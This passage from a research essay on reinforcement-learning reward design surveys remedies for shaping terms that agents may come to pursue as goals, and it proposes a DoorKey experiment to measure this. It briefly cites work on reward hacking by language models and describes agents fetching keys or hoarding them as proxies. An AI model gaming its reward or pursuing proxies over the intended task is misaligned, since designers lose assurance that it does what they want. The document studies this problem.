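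For language models trained by reinforcement learning, the nearest result comes from *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, which deliberately links reward to the position of the right answer. This tests one misleading cue rather than a program with several terms. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, warns that every added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit, and recommends developing shaping and robustness together. The warning also applies to code that grades language-model agents, but the survey does not measure how often such code leaves them with lasting goals.

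Designers therefore have to choose remedies on indirect evidence. Each of the following addresses a different part of the problem.

### Rewriting terms in potential-based form

A programmer can replace a term that pays Φ(s) at every step with its potential-based form, so that it no longer changes which policies are optimal. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that processes both images and text supplies the potential. The optimal policies stay the same even if the potential changes during training.

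Terms that depend on actions are harder to convert. A method from 2015 learns a potential for any such reward, but later researchers showed that it can change the optimal policy. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the 2015 method preserves an optimal first action, but later actions may be suboptimal.

Agents may also learn more slowly from the rewritten reward. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) drops the guarantee to allow a broader class of shaping terms, and reports that agents needed substantially less experience to learn.

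A designer also has to know which terms are only means to an end. If someone rewrote DrEureka's posture terms as potentials and left speed as the only other reward, the dragging gait could be optimal again. Posture was part of what the designers wanted, so it should affect the optimal policy.

Rewriting a shaping term in potential-based form removes misspecification but may not reduce misgeneralization. In DoorKey with locked doors, the potential-based key bonus gives almost as much reward at the pick-up as the plain one, so an agent could learn "fetch the key" from it just as easily. The later deductions wouldn't correct this if the agent never trained in open-door levels.

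### Fading the terms out or finishing on success

Designers can also use shaping early in training and then remove it. *CompetEvo* (2024), which trains simulated robots to fight each other, multiplies its dense rewards by a factor that shrinks to zero, after which the reward depends only on winning or losing. The factor usually reaches zero either halfway through training or at the end. In the second case, the agent never trains on the win-or-loss reward alone.

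*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) introduced a more careful version called policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent learns two separate sets of values: Q from the task's own reward and Φ from the shaping. It chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

and ξ falls from 1 to 0 before learning ends. (The original paper writes the second part with a minus sign because it defines Φ the other way round.) At the end, only the task's values affect the agent's choices. In the paper's test, the agent found the optimal policy even when the shaping was bad advice.

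The schedule is hard to choose. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a fixed schedule wastes experience on bad advice and may drop good advice too soon.

Another option is to switch abruptly from one reward to another. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHyVE*, studied when to switch. Their system copies a partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly on a different reward and compares the copies on the same measure of success. Early in training, the rankings were unreliable or favoured the dense reward. Later, a reward closer to the task usually ranked highest.

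Wu and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that has to open a cabinet drawer, with eight training runs per method. Some agents trained on the later reward from the start, while others switched to it after a short warm-up on a dense reward. In one set of rewards written by language models, the warm-up raised the peak success score from 0.211 to 0.639. In another generated set, it raised the peak only from 0.145 to 0.207. In a third, structured set, the peak rose from 0.215 to 0.389, but the agents that had switched fell to 0.163 by the end of training. They conclude that no single schedule suits every set of rewards.

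These experiments show that agents can often do without their shaping terms later in training, at least on this task. They don't show whether the agents stop pursuing what the terms rewarded, because Wu and colleagues didn't test them under changed conditions. The agents may not stop, since Brown and Young found that agents in their mazes kept valuing features of their first goal after 3 million steps of training on a second one. In DoorKey, every success on a locked-door level requires the key, so a final stage of training on the success signal alone would keep rewarding agents that fetch it. That stage could correct the habit only if it included levels where the key is useless.

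### Making each term conflict with success

Varied training can correct a wrong goal directly if the training situations separate the goal from its proxies and the reward is correct in them. This suggests that a designer could list the terms in the reward code and add training situations in which each term conflicts with success. For a key bonus, the designer could add situations where the doors are already open. For a term that rewards nearness to the goal, the designer could add mazes where the agent has to move away from the goal first.

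Code has a practical advantage over learned reward models here, because the designer can read the list from the program. But the designer has to remove the plain bonus, make it conditional or rewrite it before adding the new levels. Otherwise, as with regret-based training, the extra levels would teach the agent to collect the bonus.

Domain randomization like DrEureka's doesn't have this effect by itself. It makes the policy more robust by varying friction, mass and gravity, but under most of these variations the same behaviour serves both the shaping terms and the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues would call nearly all of these situations non-distinguishing.

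The main drawback of varied training is that it is harder. Variation that is too wide can make policies jerky, as happened with the 15 policies, and a program with ten terms would need ten kinds of conflict, some of which may be hard to simulate. The procedure also misses proxies that don't appear in the program, such as the keys that agents hoarded in Keys and Chests without earning a reward for them.

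### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) changes how the agent interprets the reward, whereas the remedies discussed so far change the training. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

Their main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Formally, if the true reward is w, the probability that the designer writes w̃ is proportional to

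exp(β · V(w, w̃))

Here V(w, w̃) is the average value, under the true reward w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Two rewards that produce much the same behaviour in training remain about equally likely, even if the designer wrote one of them. In new situations, the agent avoids actions that would be bad under some of the likely rewards.

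Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer doesn't consider it when writing the reward. On a map with lava, a robot that takes the reward literally drives through the lava. A cautious robot infers that the reward gives no information about lava and goes around it.

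A second test is closer to the problem with shaping terms. Two sensors always agree in training, and the written reward depends on only one of them. On the new map, one sensor reads some squares as a target while the other reads them as grass. The literal robot goes to those squares, while the cautious robot goes to a square that both sensors read as a target.

In DoorKey, suppose the written reward pays for the goal and for the key, and all training doors are locked. "Only the goal matters" and "the goal and the key both matter" would lead to the same behaviour there, so the agent should take both seriously. In the open-door level, the two routes have these values:

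| Possible true reward | Direct route | Detour by way of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Only the goal matters | 0.904 | 0.818 |
| The goal and the key both matter | 0.904 | 1.008 |
| The goal counts only with the key in hand | 0 | 0.818 |

The agent's choice of route depends heavily on which rewards it considers. An agent that picks the route with the better worst case goes straight to the goal if it considers only the first two rewards. The third reward also fits the locked-door levels, and when the agent includes it, the worst case for the direct route drops to 0, so the agent fetches the key.

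The method suits generated rewards in one respect. Eureka keeps a program because it trained a successful policy in the simulator, and the method assumes almost the same about a human designer's choice. A bonus for keys in a Eureka program is therefore good evidence that the bonus helped in training, but it does little to show that anyone wants keys.

Inverse reward design takes a lot of computation, however. To turn the formula into exact probabilities, the agent has to add up the values for every reward the designer could have written, and each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum with a sample of rewards, or treat the written reward as a set of demonstrations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later extension, still requires a prior over possible true rewards and a workable way to update it.

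*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to define caution: maximizing the worst case for each state, maximizing it for each whole trajectory, or comparing each state with a reference point. These definitions can lead to different choices. A frozen policy can't use any of them, because the method needs an agent that plans or retrains in the new conditions.

*GIFT* (2026) describes a related method for learned rewards. It bases the reward on the person's inferred intent instead of correlations in the training data, and is meant to make the reward carry over to new conditions without retraining.

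### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap in DoorKey. Researchers would train four groups of agents on the same locked-door levels:

- One group trains on reward programs written by a language model.
- One trains on the same programs with every shaping term in potential-based form.
- One trains on the sparse success signal.
- One trains on a reward model learned from comparisons of recordings of those levels.

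All four groups must do the task well before the test. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents without shaping rarely solved the 8×8 board but almost always solved the 5×5 one, so every group could start on the small board and move to larger ones. The researchers should set one standard for all groups, such as 95% success, and report how many agents in each group failed to meet it.

The first group needs many different programs. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of program explained most of the variation in success, so thirty agents each trained on a different program would be more informative than thirty trained on the same one.

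After training, the researchers would freeze the policies and apply one shift for each shaping term, plus one in which no term conflicts with success:

| Shaping term | Shift | Sign that the policy pursues the term |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the key | The door is already open | It fetches the key first |
| Bonus for opening the door | The agent holds the key and the wall has an open gap | It unlocks the door before going through the gap |
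| Nearness to the goal | The only route first leads away from the goal | It stays at the nearest point it can reach |
| None | The board is larger | None, but failure here indicates lost competence |

For each policy and each shift, they would record the success rate and run the original reward program on the recordings to see how much of each term the policy collected. This works for all four groups, including those that never received the term as a reward. A simple measure is

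pursuit = (T − T₀)/(T₁ − T₀)

where T is the amount of the term the policy collects, T₀ is the amount on the best route to the goal, and T₁ is the most that any policy could collect. A value near 0 means that the policy ignores the term when it isn't useful, and a value near 1 means that it collects all it can.

The clearest support for the worry would be if agents trained on the generated programs scored high and those trained on success alone scored low, with both groups still competent. In that case, if agents in the potential-based group ignored the useless key, rewriting the terms would be a good remedy. If they fetched it as often as the first group, the early guidance would be the cause, even when it doesn't change the optimal policy.

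If agents trained on success alone fetched the key just as often, the shaping terms would not be the cause, because training on the task itself would be enough to produce the proxy. If every group ignored the key and reached the goal, that would be evidence against the risk for this term. A general collapse in performance, including on the larger board, would be evidence of lost competence and would not settle the question. Results from the fourth group would show whether learned reward models have the same problem.

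A negative result would be weak evidence unless the groups were large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40% of agents fetching the key, the researchers would need nearly 100 agents per group. They could also give half of the first group a final stage of training that rewards only success, to test that remedy in the same experiment.
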